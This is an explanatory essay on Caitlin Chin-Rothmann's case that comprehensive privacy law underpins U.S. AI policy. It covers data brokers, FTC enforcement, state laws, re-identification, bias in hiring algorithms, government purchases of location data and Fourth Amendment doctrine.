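# Caitlin Chin-Rothmann on privacy and civil liberties as foundations of U.S. AI policy

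## Chin-Rothmann's work and the U.S. privacy law behind it

Caitlin Chin-Rothmann is a technology policy researcher who writes about data privacy, surveillance and artificial intelligence in the United States. Her central claim is that the country cannot govern AI well unless it also governs personal data. Personal data is information that can reasonably be linked to an identifiable person, including whatever a company infers about that person. Developers train AI systems on very large amounts of data, and the finished systems use still more data to draw conclusions about people. A law that regulates only AI systems therefore leaves people exposed, because companies can still collect and trade whatever data they like. She wants a comprehensive national privacy law that covers how companies in all sectors handle personal data, which the United States did not have when she wrote. She also wants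 separate limits on the government agencies that buy such data.

After earning a master's degree in public policy at Georgetown University, Chin-Rothmann worked as a research analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, where she mostly followed federal and state privacy bills. She then became a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute best known for its work on national security. CSIS now lists her as a former fellow. Her publications up to 2023 are under the name Caitlin Chin.

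Her longest Brookings text is *Bridging the gaps* (Kerry, Morris and colleagues, 2020), a June report she wrote with Cameron Kerry, John Morris and Nicol Turner Lee. It reviewed the main privacy bills then before Congress and proposed compromises where the parties were deadlocked. The four also drafted a model bill, which Gray and Sanderson, in *Endgame Issues*, described as an attempt at consensus among sharply divided stakeholders. A few months earlier, she and Kerry had published a short Brookings commentary on privacy notices, *Hitting refresh on privacy policies*. Turner Lee and Chin (2022), in *Police surveillance and facial recognition*, argued that surveillance has fallen hardest on communities of color.

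Chin-Rothmann's most detailed argument is in *Surveillance for Sale* (Chin, 2023), which she wrote alone. It examines data brokers, companies that gather personal data, mostly about people they have no direct dealings with, and sell or share it, including with government agencies. CSIS's *Protecting Data Privacy as a Baseline for Responsible AI*, a much shorter question-and-answer explainer from 2024, states the AI thesis most directly. Most of the evidence on what companies collect, and on how little the law stops them, is in the 2023 report, which is about the data trade rather than AI as such.

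### Protection by sector

Congress has written privacy law one industry at a time. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 covers schools. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) covers medical providers and health insurers, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires companies to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from children under 13. Sector-specific rules make some sense, since a hospital and a shoe shop hold data for different reasons, but Chin-Rothmann objects that they leave out businesses outside the regulated sectors, above all apps, digital platforms and data brokers.

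Health data is the clearest example of the problem. If a clinic treats a woman for depression, HIPAA restricts what the clinic and her insurer may do with the diagnosis. Chin described this as a general duty to obtain express consent before sharing, but the actual rule is less strict. The clinic may send the record to another doctor, or to the insurer for payment, without asking her, but it may not sell the record to a marketer without her written authorization.

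If she enters the same symptoms in a mood-tracking app unconnected to the clinic or the insurer, HIPAA does not bind the app or a broker that buys its data. The law applies based on the kind of organization that holds the data, not on the information itself. Even if she discloses nothing about her health to anyone outside the clinic, the broker can guess at depression from her purchases, age and neighborhood, and HIPAA does not cover that guess either.

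Chin cited work by the Duke University researcher Joanne Kim, who found that several brokers may hold contact information that identifies users of mental health apps. She also cited a 2022 letter in which three senators told the therapy services BetterHelp and Talkspace that the data they called anonymous could still identify people. Regulators have tried to fill part of the gap with narrower policies, but a later administration can reverse them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, has since rescinded a Biden-era policy that required health apps and smart devices to warn users when a breach exposed their medical data, according to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*.

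Location data follows the same pattern. The Federal Communications Commission regulates phone carriers, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the commission in its effort to fine AT&T and Verizon for selling access to customers' locations, as Karl Bode reported on Techdirt's *location data* page. A weather app can record much the same movements from the same phone, but if it sells them to a broker, neither the app's company nor the broker answers to the commission for the sale.

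### Notice and consent

Where no sector statute applies, companies usually rely on notice and consent, which lets them use data as their privacy policies describe once the user has clicked to accept. In the Brookings commentary, Kerry and Chin-Rothmann gave three reasons why this works badly. People face so many notices that they click without reading. Companies know far more about their own data practices than even a careful customer could find out. Customers also rarely have a real choice about what happens to their data after collection. Kerry and Chin-Rothmann quoted the law professor Woody Hartzog, who had told Congress that "the control companies promise people is an illusion", since companies design the boxes that people get to tick. By then, lawmakers of both parties were complaining about privacy policies, but they kept building bills around them. One bipartisan House draft used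 the word "consent" 37 times, and another House bill used it 58 times.

Better notices might ease those three problems. The objection Chin added in 2023 is harder to address because it concerns companies with which the user has no relationship. Someone who taps "I consent" in an app has chosen to deal with the app's maker, but not with the broker that later buys the data. The user typically does not learn the broker's name and cannot control whom it sells to. Refusing consent is also impractical. The average American uses almost 50 apps per device each month, by one estimate she cited, and nearly all digital platforms share data with third parties, so a person who declined every transfer would have to give up a good deal of ordinary work, shopping and conversation.

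Chin-Rothmann's preferred alternative is data minimization, the rule that an organization collects, keeps and shares only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The company must follow this rule whatever the user clicked. Consumer Reports (2026) made the same case to California's privacy agency in May, calling notice and choice a failed regime and asking for substantive defaults.

Chin-Rothmann and Consumer Reports would both keep notices, however. The Brookings commentary recommended two kinds. One is a full technical disclosure that regulators, journalists and advocates can use to check a company's conduct, even if hardly any customers read it. The other is a brief prompt when a user makes a decision, such as the iPhone pop-up that appears when an app asks for the phone's location. The full disclosure is important to enforcement because the FTC has built most of its privacy cases on what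 companies say about themselves.

### The FTC and the Kochava case

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" across most of the economy. Deception is easier to prove than unfairness because the agency can compare what a company said with what it did. In an August 2026 case, for example, the FTC finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over charges that they had misled their customers about an AI-powered marketing service that supposedly worked by "active listening" (FTC, 2026).

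A company can avoid a deception charge by promising very little or by disclosing what it does with data. Chin quoted the advice that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, drew from the FTC's record in 2015: "do the bare-minimum on privacy". She noted that data brokers such as Oracle and Epsilon state in their policies that they combine data from thousands of companies.

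To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by any benefit. The agency tested this theory in August 2022, when it sued Kochava, an Idaho data broker, for selling location data from hundreds of millions of mobile devices. The data could reveal visits to reproductive health clinics, places of worship and addiction recovery centers.

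In May 2023 the court dismissed the complaint because it found that the alleged intrusion was "not sufficiently severe to constitute substantial injury". Chin published her report the following month and took the dismissal as a sign of how limited the agency's power was. That was a fair reading at the time, but the judge had left the FTC free to amend its complaint, and in February 2024 he refused to dismiss the new version, according to the National Law Review. He refused again in February 2025, Law360 reported. The parties announced a settlement on May 4, 2026, and on June 25 Judge B. Lynn Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho signed the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Other Relief* (2026).

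The 2024 ruling matters more for the law than the settlement does. In Notice & Comment's *FTC’s Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*, three former federal enforcement officials, Stephanie Nguyen, Robin Moore and Seth Frotman, write that under the ruling, an invasion of privacy can itself be the injury, without some further loss such as theft or a lost job. They add that the FTC need not trace actual harm to Kochava's own data, because harm from the sale of similar data can show that injury is likely.

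The order forbids Kochava and its subsidiary, Collective Data Solutions, to sell or share precise location data that ties a person to a sensitive place: a medical facility, a religious organization, a school or childcare provider, a shelter, or a military or federal law enforcement site. They may do so only if they deal with the person directly, have express consent and use the data for a service the person asked for. The subsidiary must also check that people consented to the collection of location data it gets from suppliers, and must let people withdraw consent and have their data deleted. The companies admitted no wrongdoing and the order requires no payment. The order's definition of precise location data excludes data that federal agencies use for national security, a gap directly relevant to Chin-Rothmann's concern about government buyers.

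Nguyen and her co-authors considered the Kochava order weaker than a 2024 order against another broker, X-Mode Social. The X-Mode order also covered union offices, correctional facilities and services for immigrants and refugees. Nguyen and her co-authors list childcare sites as missing from the Kochava order too, but it does cover them. The X-Mode order restricted the company's own use of sensitive location data as well as its sale, and barred it from keeping data indefinitely. For AI, the missing restriction on use seems the most serious omission, because a broker can sort people into categories such as "Medicare interest" and act on the result without selling any records.

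They also read the Kochava line of cases as a break with notice and consent. I would put it more cautiously, because under the text of the order, consent clearly still decides most of what the companies may do. The order changes the standard for consent. The person must receive a conspicuous disclosure separate from any privacy policy, and agreement that a company obtains through a manipulative interface does not count.

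The outcome partly weakens and partly supports Chin-Rothmann's argument. The FTC's unfairness authority reaches further than it appeared to in June 2023, so the agency had more power over brokers than the first dismissal suggested. But it needed almost four years to restrain one company and its subsidiary, under an order that expires after ten years. The favorable rulings came from a single trial judge on motions to dismiss, and because of the settlement, no court will try the facts. The order does not bind competitors with the same business, though they have reason to worry.

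Cases of that length also require staff. Chin reported that in 2019 the FTC had about 50 employees focused on data privacy, while the United Kingdom's Information Commissioner's Office had around 700 for data protection, in a country with a fifth of the U.S. population and roughly a tenth of its GDP. These figures are now out of date, and the comparison was always rough because the British office enforces a general data protection statute, which gives it duties the FTC does not have. Still, the comparison suggests that a new federal law would achieve little without a larger agency to enforce it, and Chin called for both.

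### State privacy laws

Without a federal privacy statute, states have passed their own. Chin counted eight with general privacy laws in June 2023: California, Utah, Virginia, Colorado, Connecticut, Iowa, Indiana and Tennessee. More states have passed such laws since. The laws she counted give residents rights over the data that companies hold about them, such as access and deletion, and impose data minimization to varying degrees. California and Vermont also require data brokers to register with the state, which lets residents find out which brokers exist. By November 2022, 515 companies had registered in California.

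The laws differ on the issue closest to AI, automated profiling, which is the use of software to evaluate or predict something about a person from their data. By her account, California's law let people opt out of it and Utah's did not, so a person's rights against the same algorithm could depend on where they lived. A year later, in the CSIS explainer, she still found state and local rules on profiling, facial recognition and biased hiring tools inconsistent.

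Even after a right becomes law, its effect can depend on how regulators implement it. The law firm Freshfields noted that California's privacy agency narrowed its proposed AI-related regulations in May 2025. New regulations under the state's privacy act took effect in January 2026.

State privacy statutes can let enforcers act without showing the false promise or substantial injury they would need under Section 5. FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million to settle California's claims that it had shared website visitors' data with advertisers without telling the visitors or offering an opt-out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. California could base its case on the missing notice and choice alone. That is an advantage over the FTC's position in Kochava, but a company that provides notice and choice can still share the data of everyone who does not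 opt out.

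## How AI turns personal data into privacy loss and discrimination

In the 2024 CSIS explainer, Chin-Rothmann describes how training AI systems leads, step by step, to particular people being harmed. Developers need huge datasets, so companies collect more data and keep it longer. Algorithms find patterns in the stored data, infer private facts from it, and sometimes identify the people behind "anonymous" records. A company or agency then uses the results to set prices, approve loans, choose workers or decide who gets benefits. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

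### Training data and retention

To show how fast the demand for data has grown, Chin-Rothmann wrote that by some estimates ChatGPT's training dataset grew from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 175 billion in 2020. These figures are actually the sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, not the sizes of their training datasets. Parameters are the numerical weights a model learns during training.

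The training data did grow, but only about 30-fold, compared with a 117-fold increase in parameters. Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview from a cloud computing company, puts GPT-2's training text at 40 gigabytes, or roughly 10 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and GPT-3's at 300 billion. Her argument still holds after this correction, because it requires only that demand for data rose steeply.

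A bigger problem with the example is that GPT-3 learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia. Web pages contain plenty of personal information, but the growth of language models doesn't explain why an app would keep years of location history. Chin gave a better explanation in 2023: storage became cheap, and companies in every sector began to use predictive algorithms, which made old records worth keeping. As she noted, the FTC found in 2014 that some of the nine large data brokers it studied kept all their data indefinitely unless a contract forbade it. Chatbots have since given companies another reason to keep data, and large technology firms have been rewriting their user agreements so that they can train on personal information.

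### Inference

An algorithmic inference is a prediction about a person drawn from other data about them. Chin-Rothmann gives the example of a data broker that predicts someone's income, religion, relationship status or politics from their shopping history, web browsing and location.

Even mundane data can reveal private facts. In *Testimony Before the US Senate Committee on Judiciary*, Susan Landau (2022), a Tufts University professor who studies surveillance, described Stanford research that used only public information and records of who called whom, when and for how long. The researchers could tell that someone had suffered a relapse of multiple sclerosis, or was having an abortion. Landau also told the senators that an app that knows a phone's starting point can track it through its motion and magnetic sensors, even when the user has refused it GPS access.

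This is a reason to prefer data minimization to a law that protects only a list of sensitive categories. Such a list would probably leave out call times and sensor readings, which a general limit on collecting, keeping and sharing data would cover.

### Re-identification

Chin argued in 2023, citing Landau's testimony, that "often only four data points are required" to re-identify someone, even after companies strip out names before sharing data, as they often say they do. Landau had made a narrower claim, that four *location* points are often enough, at least in periods when people work outside the home. Landau named no study, but the number almost certainly comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013).

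De Montjoye and colleagues studied fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's location by the hour and the nearest antenna. They measured how many known points it takes to narrow the dataset to one person's record. Someone might know, for example, that a woman was near the station at eight on Monday, downtown at noon, near a gym on Tuesday evening and across town on Saturday morning. Four such points were enough to single out 95% of the people in the data.

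Singling out a record does not by itself name its owner, because whoever does it must already know the four points. Some critics thought it unrealistic that anyone would know them. In The Markup's *Your Location Is a Universal Identifier* (2022), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye replied that anyone who has used social media should see how easy such points are to find. A long enough record can also identify its owner without any outside sighting. Chin's example is Fog Data Science, a broker that says it collects no names but sells phone histories long enough to show where the owner sleeps. She also cites Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, who identified by name over 40% of a set of supposedly anonymous volunteers in a DNA project by matching their details to public records such as voter rolls.

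Other critics argued that the 95% figure came from a small dataset and that people would blend into a larger crowd. El Emam estimated that only 1% would stand out among about 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this on three months of records for a million people. As they enlarged their sample from 100,000 people to the full million, the share they could single out with three points fell only from 98% to 93%. Extrapolating with a model, they estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. Assuming that people move independently of one another, they could prove only that the share would be at least 22% with four points, or 87% with five.

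The share also varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports nearly 75% for four points in Shenzhen, China. So Chin's claim holds if "data points" means places and times, but the figure does not apply to four arbitrary facts about a person.

### A decision about price

Chin-Rothmann uses General Motors as her example of the last step. Until March 2024, the carmaker sold brokers data on its customers' trip lengths, speed and other driving habits, and insurers used it in pricing those customers' coverage. This is firmer evidence than some of the cases in her 2023 report, where she described how LexisNexis had sorted people into 442 lifestyle categories to predict their medical costs. The company said in 2018 that this had not yet affected anyone's premiums.

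The problem in the General Motors case, however, was that people who bought a car ended up supplying evidence to an insurer. This did not require the intermediate steps of re-identifying an anonymous driver or inferring a hidden trait. Data minimization addresses the problem directly, because a carmaker does not need to send trip records to a broker for a car to run. The case is not obviously one of discrimination, since a premium based on real driving may be more accurate than one based on age or zip code. It therefore strongly supports a privacy law but offers little evidence about whether such a law would also make algorithms fair.

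### Hiring tools and the search for intent

Chin wrote about fairness in a 2019 Brookings report, *Assessing employer intent when AI hiring tools are biased*. She opened with Word2vec, a model that learned associations between words from the contexts in which they appeared in Google News articles totaling millions of words. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft and Boston University found that it had learned gender stereotypes from the news, overwhelmingly about jobs, and neutralized the biased associations in their own version. Chin used this example to ask whether hiring software might have the same flaw, though Word2vec does not screen applicants and so shows only how bias can get from text into a model.

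A rejected job applicant can sue for discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by showing either disparate treatment or disparate impact. Disparate treatment means that the employer intended to discriminate. Disparate impact means that a rule or tool burdens a protected group more than others, even if no one intended it. Chin wrote about intent because other papers in the same series covered disparate impact.

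Agencies traditionally look for intent in an employer's stated preferences, in circumstantial evidence such as an improper remark, and in hiring statistics. They may find none when hiring software is involved, because it can rank women lower without anyone having intended it. Most employers buy their tools from vendors, often don't know which factors drive the rankings or what data the vendor used, and usually can't change the tool. The vendor typically keeps race and sex out of the inputs.

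Chin proposed four questions for such cases. Did the hiring manager want to treat a protected group worse? Did the manager make a real effort to be fair, for instance through human supervision or self-audits? How badly would a wrong finding hurt the applicant or the employer? Could both sides reasonably get the evidence they need? The second question matters most. Under it, an employer who skips reasonable safeguards, or can't show that the tool is relevant to the job, may come under suspicion. That treats carelessness as a sign of intent, which brings her test quite close to disparate impact.

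### The four-fifths rule

Federal agencies use a rule of thumb to spot disparate impact, which is that the lower group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths (0.80) of the higher group's. If a screening tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70, so the tool fails. It would have to recommend at least 40 of the women to pass.

Small samples can fail by luck, so analysts also check statistical significance. They divide the gap between the two rates by the variation that chance alone would produce, and look for a result of at least 1.96. Overall the tool recommended 42.5% of applicants, so the calculation is:

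z = (0.50 − 0.35) / √[0.425 × 0.575 × (1/100 + 1/100)] ≈ 2.15

The gap is statistically significant. With only 40 men and 40 women and the same two rates, z would be about 1.36, and the ratio of 0.70 could easily be due to chance.

A tool that fails the rule can still be legal. The employer can argue that it serves a legitimate business purpose, though the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve that purpose with less disparity. In Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas warn that the business defense may be too easy to make for machine learning tools. Employers can justify a tool by showing that it predicts job performance, which is what developers build these models to do. But if the measure of performance is a manager's biased reviews, an accurate model will reproduce the bias.

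In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) applied the rule to real decisions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Chin had named pymetrics in 2019 as an example of algorithmic assessment. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database, then uses the model to determine whether to recommend each applicant.

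| Group | Share of applications recommended | Ratio to white rate | Positions with adverse impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |

Across all applications, every group passes, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported. But federal guidelines apply job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data to test, after a correction for running so many tests. About 26% of Black applicants' applications went to such positions. (This is not a rejection rate.)

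The disparities appeared even though the games asked nothing about race and pymetrics says it tries to remove bias from every model. About 60% of applicants had no race on record, so the ratios describe only those who disclosed it. The study also did not test whether the games predict job performance, so it doesn't show for how many of these positions the screening would have lost in court.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

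The federal government is now abandoning this test. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) Title VII guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central claim is that disparate impact covers only practices with "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination" (quoted in Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). Under the opinion, selection procedures such as aptitude tests would also be presumed to be related to the job.

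The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The FTC, the main federal privacy enforcer, has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

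Gail Heriot makes a serious argument against the doctrine in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*. She points out that nearly any job requirement disadvantages some group, which leaves employers under suspicion for ordinary choices. The Justice Department adds that employers will then hire by race to protect themselves. The pymetrics data are a partial answer to Heriot, since the test flagged about one position in ten for Black applicants and fewer than one in a hundred for white or Hispanic applicants. But pymetrics had been trying to avoid such results, so ordinary job requirements might be flagged more often.

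Law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson reply that the opinion misdescribes how the standard of proof works (Legal Theory Blog, *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). The opinion does not repeal Title VII or bind the courts, and workers can still sue. In October the Supreme Court took a school admissions case that could affect the question. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the justices will consider whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy was intentionally discriminatory.

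If the Justice Department's view prevails, the problem in Chin's 2019 report becomes much more serious, because an applicant would need evidence of likely intent to discriminate. An employer who bought an opaque tool in good faith could truthfully say it had no such intent.

### Minimization and bias audits

Chin-Rothmann argues for privacy law partly in the hope that it would reduce discrimination, which it sometimes would. An algorithm that isn't given race can still infer it from a proxy, such as a zip code or a shopping habit, and data minimization leaves fewer proxies available. It may help most with job advertising, where platforms use search histories and demographics to decide who sees an opening. Plaintiffs in a 2018 lawsuit accused Facebook of letting employers target job ads by gender, race and zip code, and the parties settled before a court ruled. A four-fifths calculation on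 applicants would miss people who didn't apply because they never saw the ad.

Minimization would do much less about the pymetrics results. Applicants played the games to apply for a job, and the company used their scores for that stated purpose. Pymetrics now stores the results and reuses them when someone applies to another of its clients within 330 days. A strict rule might stop that, but the applicant would then play again and might well get a similar score. Applicants supply the data themselves in an even simpler example from Raghavan and Barocas, where a screener favors people who list lacrosse on their résumés, a sport the two associate with affluent white men.

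Privacy rules can also make bias harder to detect, because nobody can calculate a selection rate for Black applicants without knowing which applicants are Black. Raghavan and Barocas found that vendors commonly use protected traits while they build and test a model, then withhold them when the model scores people. That testing requires collecting the data first, and applicants have good reason to hesitate before telling an employer about a disability or their sexual orientation.

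Chin-Rothmann notes that the European Union's AI Act lets organizations use sensitive information to detect and correct bias. As adopted in 2024, the Act allows this for high-risk systems, and only where other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The exception is consistent with her definition of data minimization, because a bias audit is a stated purpose that needs particular data. An American law could take the same approach by letting auditors keep the data separate from hiring managers and delete it afterwards. The federal government is moving in the opposite direction. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the EEOC voted to eliminate the EEO-1, its report on workforce demographics, and opened a public comment period. The EEO-1 covers employees, not applicants, so it could not replace an audit of a screening tool, but it is one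 of the few sources that might prompt one.

All this supports the view that discrimination needs its own law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes this case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She judges a screening device by whether it measures what the job requires. A privacy regulator would ask where the data came from and who received it, and a tool could satisfy the regulator on both points while rejecting qualified people for irrelevant reasons. Individual privacy rights don't solve the problem, because disparate impact shows up only across a group. An applicant can't see the pattern from her own rejection, and opting out of automated screening doesn't protect the other applicants.

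Chin-Rothmann's proposals could accommodate this objection. In 2024 she recommended that federal legislation make AI developers and users responsible for mitigating the "actual impacts of their algorithms", as well as the privacy risks. That duty could cover the pymetrics models if Congress defined the impacts to include unequal selection rates. It would be a civil rights rule within a privacy statute, and it would require demographic data that a badly drafted minimization rule might forbid.

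## How commercial data reaches government surveillance

When a government agency buys someone's location history, that person usually never finds out, and no judge has to approve the purchase. Chin argued in 2023 that agencies use these purchases to avoid the legal process they would have to follow if they demanded the same records.

### From a weather app to an agency

Suppose a woman lets a weather app use her phone's location to show the local forecast. In an August 2026 Criminal Legal News article that shares its main title with Chin's report, Richard Resch describes two ways her location data can leave the app. A data broker may have paid the developer to include a software development kit, code that collects the phone's location whenever the app has access to it. Or the app may sell its ad space through real-time bidding, an automated auction that takes milliseconds. The bid request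 can include the phone's advertising ID and GPS coordinates, which bidders can keep even if they lose the auction.

An aggregator then combines the record with others from many suppliers. The record has no name on it, but a phone's regular movements often identify its owner. Gravy Analytics was a major aggregator, and its subsidiary Venntel sold location data to Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Chin reported that the two agencies used the data to track people along the Mexican border.

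What the law requires depends on how the agency gets the woman's movements:

| How the agency gets the data | What it needs |
| --- | --- |
| Demands her cell-site history from her phone carrier | Generally a warrant, under *Carpenter* (2018) |
| Demands her Location History from Google | Generally a warrant, since *Chatrie* (2026) treats this as a search |
| Buys similar records from a broker | In practice, only the money |

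The difference comes partly from the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government without a court order or subpoena. Congress passed it before there were many app developers or location brokers, and it doesn't cover them. Even a phone company could sell location data to a broker, which could then sell it to the police. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law describes such data as "effectively laundered through a middleman". In 2018, Senator Ron Wyden drew attention to such sales by the four big carriers. Fines from the Federal Communications Commission have since made these sales riskier, but the weather app's data doesn't reach brokers through carriers.

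### What the brokers sell

Price does little to limit this trade. Fog Data Science advertised location histories going back to 2017 from over 250 million U.S. devices. It sold access to federal, state and local police for under $10,000 a year, sometimes after a free trial.

Chin also cited reports that the broker Mobilewalla had monitored the location history of about 17,000 people at Black Lives Matter demonstrations in mid-2020. She did not say that Mobilewalla gave the results to any agency, so the case shows only what a broker can do. Her example of the prayer apps Muslim Pro and Salaat First is more clearly linked to the government, because the brokers X-Mode and Predicio reportedly sold information from the apps to Defense Department contractors.

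The best evidence about government buyers comes from the government. In January 2022 a panel of advisers to the Director of National Intelligence reported on commercially available information, which is data that anyone, including an agency, can buy or license from a company. The director's office declassified their report in June 2023, the month Chin published hers. The advisers confirmed that intelligence agencies had bought the same types of phone location records that *Carpenter* concerned. Some agencies lacked proper privacy safeguards, and the director's office did not know the full extent of the purchases across the 18 intelligence units. (President Biden's 2023 order later called for a review of purchased data.)

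### What AI adds

An agency can't do much with billions of photos or posts unless it can search them, and AI makes that easy. Clearview AI copies images from public websites and lets police upload a photo to find matching ones. In their 2022 Brookings paper, Turner Lee and Chin put its database at about 10 billion images, compared with about 640 million in the FBI's databases. They also counted over 3,100 federal and local agencies that had worked with the company by 2021. A person who has never posted anything can still end up in such a database by standing in the background of someone else's picture.

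Face matching has led police to arrest the wrong people. Turner Lee and Chin name three Black men to whom this happened, Nijeer Parks, Robert Williams and Michael Oliver. They also cite a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru in which three commercial systems misclassified gender in 20.8% to 34.7% of images of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of images of lighter-skinned men. Classifying gender is a different task from matching a face to a name, so a 2019 federal test of 189 programs is more relevant. It found that programs developed in the United States were significantly more likely to make errors with Black, Asian and Native American faces than with white ones.

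Both studies are old, and the technology has probably improved. But Turner Lee and Chin argued that even perfect accuracy would not make its use fair. Police stop and arrest Black and Latino people more often, so officers are more likely to run searches on them, and police databases hold more of their faces. I don't think better accuracy weakens that argument, and it would also make everyone at a protest easier to identify.

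Software can scan social media on a similar scale. In late 2020 the Los Angeles Police Department tested a program called ABTShield on millions of tweets, looking for terms such as "solidarity" and "lives matter". Chin objected that the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) social media analysis used vague keywords and missed context and satire. Current language models handle context much better than a keyword search, which weakens her objection about accuracy but also makes it practical to monitor many more people.

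Predictive policing software, such as PredPol's, forecasts crime from past police data so that departments can adjust their patrols. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of drug use, but police have always sent two-thirds of their patrols to one of them. That neighborhood will produce roughly two-thirds of the drug arrests. A model trained on those arrests will recommend the same split, and the next year's arrests will seem to confirm the forecast. The effect should be weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because those records depend less on where officers go. Since the biased data here comes from the police's own records, a ban on buying from brokers would not help, but Chin's proposal that agencies regularly audit their automated tools for disparate impact might.

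Turner Lee and Chin place these tools in a long history of surveillance of communities of color. The FBI tracked Martin Luther King Jr., and New York police watched mosques and Muslim student groups for years after September 11, 2001. The closest precedent for the data trade is from the Second World War, when the government took census data that people had given for a different purpose and used it to find and intern 120,000 Japanese Americans.

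### Checking *Gonzalez v. ICE*

Chin's largest claim about the harm from bad data doesn't hold up. She wrote that ICE arrested about two million people from 2008 to 2019 based on error-prone databases that data brokers had helped build, and that a federal judge ruled the practice unconstitutional in *Gonzalez v. ICE*.

Gerardo Gonzalez is a U.S. citizen born in Los Angeles. After police arrested him in December 2012, an ICE agent searched for his name in several databases. One listed his birthplace as Mexico, and the agent found no record of a lawful entry. Without interviewing him, ICE issued a detainer, a request that the jail hold him past his release date so that ICE could take him into custody. The detainer prevented him from getting out on bail when he became eligible.

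The judge did rule for Gonzalez in 2019, but the two million figure comes from the National Immigrant Justice Center, which helped represent him, not from the judge's findings. The database claim covered only detainers from agents in one federal district in California, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019), though one office there also sent detainers to most other states after hours. A detainer is also not an ICE arrest. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Gerardo Gonzalez v. Ice* (2020) cites trial evidence that ICE never took custody of up to 80% of the people named in that office's detainers. The databases the opinion lists are law enforcement and immigration systems, so the case is not good evidence about data brokers.

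The appeals court also threw out the injunction against detainers based only on database searches in September 2020, almost three years before Chin's report. It held that the judge's findings on the databases' reliability were incomplete and that he had not assessed the error rate of the system as a whole. It sent the claim back for reconsideration without deciding that the databases were reliable. The Congressional Research Service (2020) noted that the decision effectively let ICE continue issuing these detainers.

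The two sides later settled. According to the National Immigrant Justice Center, the five-year agreement took effect in March 2025 and bars ICE from issuing certain detainers without a neutral review of probable cause. Gonzalez's experience still supports Chin's broader point that an innocent person can lose his freedom because of an inaccurate record.

### Is buying a record a search?

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant based on probable cause to conduct a search. In two cases from the 1970s, about bank records and dialed phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. If the doctrine applied to phone location data, an agency could buy or demand the data without a warrant.

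In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to apply the doctrine to 127 days of cell-site records, which show which towers a phone has connected to. It reasoned that the records are deeply revealing and that a phone generates them without its owner doing anything beyond turning it on. But the Court described its decision as narrow, and the government had demanded the records in that case, not bought them. The Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2021 that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying data. The acting general counsel of DHS had reached a similar conclusion in 2020.

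Orin Kerr, a law professor now at Stanford, agrees with the agencies on this. In his 2021 essay *Buying Data and the Fourth Amendment*, he concluded that the government may buy location data without a warrant. On this view, the Amendment limits when the government may take information, and a company that willingly sells its own records has had nothing taken.

Four researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that the reasoning in *Carpenter* is broad enough to require a warrant for other sensitive data. Tokson (2024) goes further, arguing that the government violates the Fourth Amendment when it buys sensitive phone data. He writes that people keep such data private in practice and don't give up their rights by using an app, since permission requests typically include nothing about selling the data.

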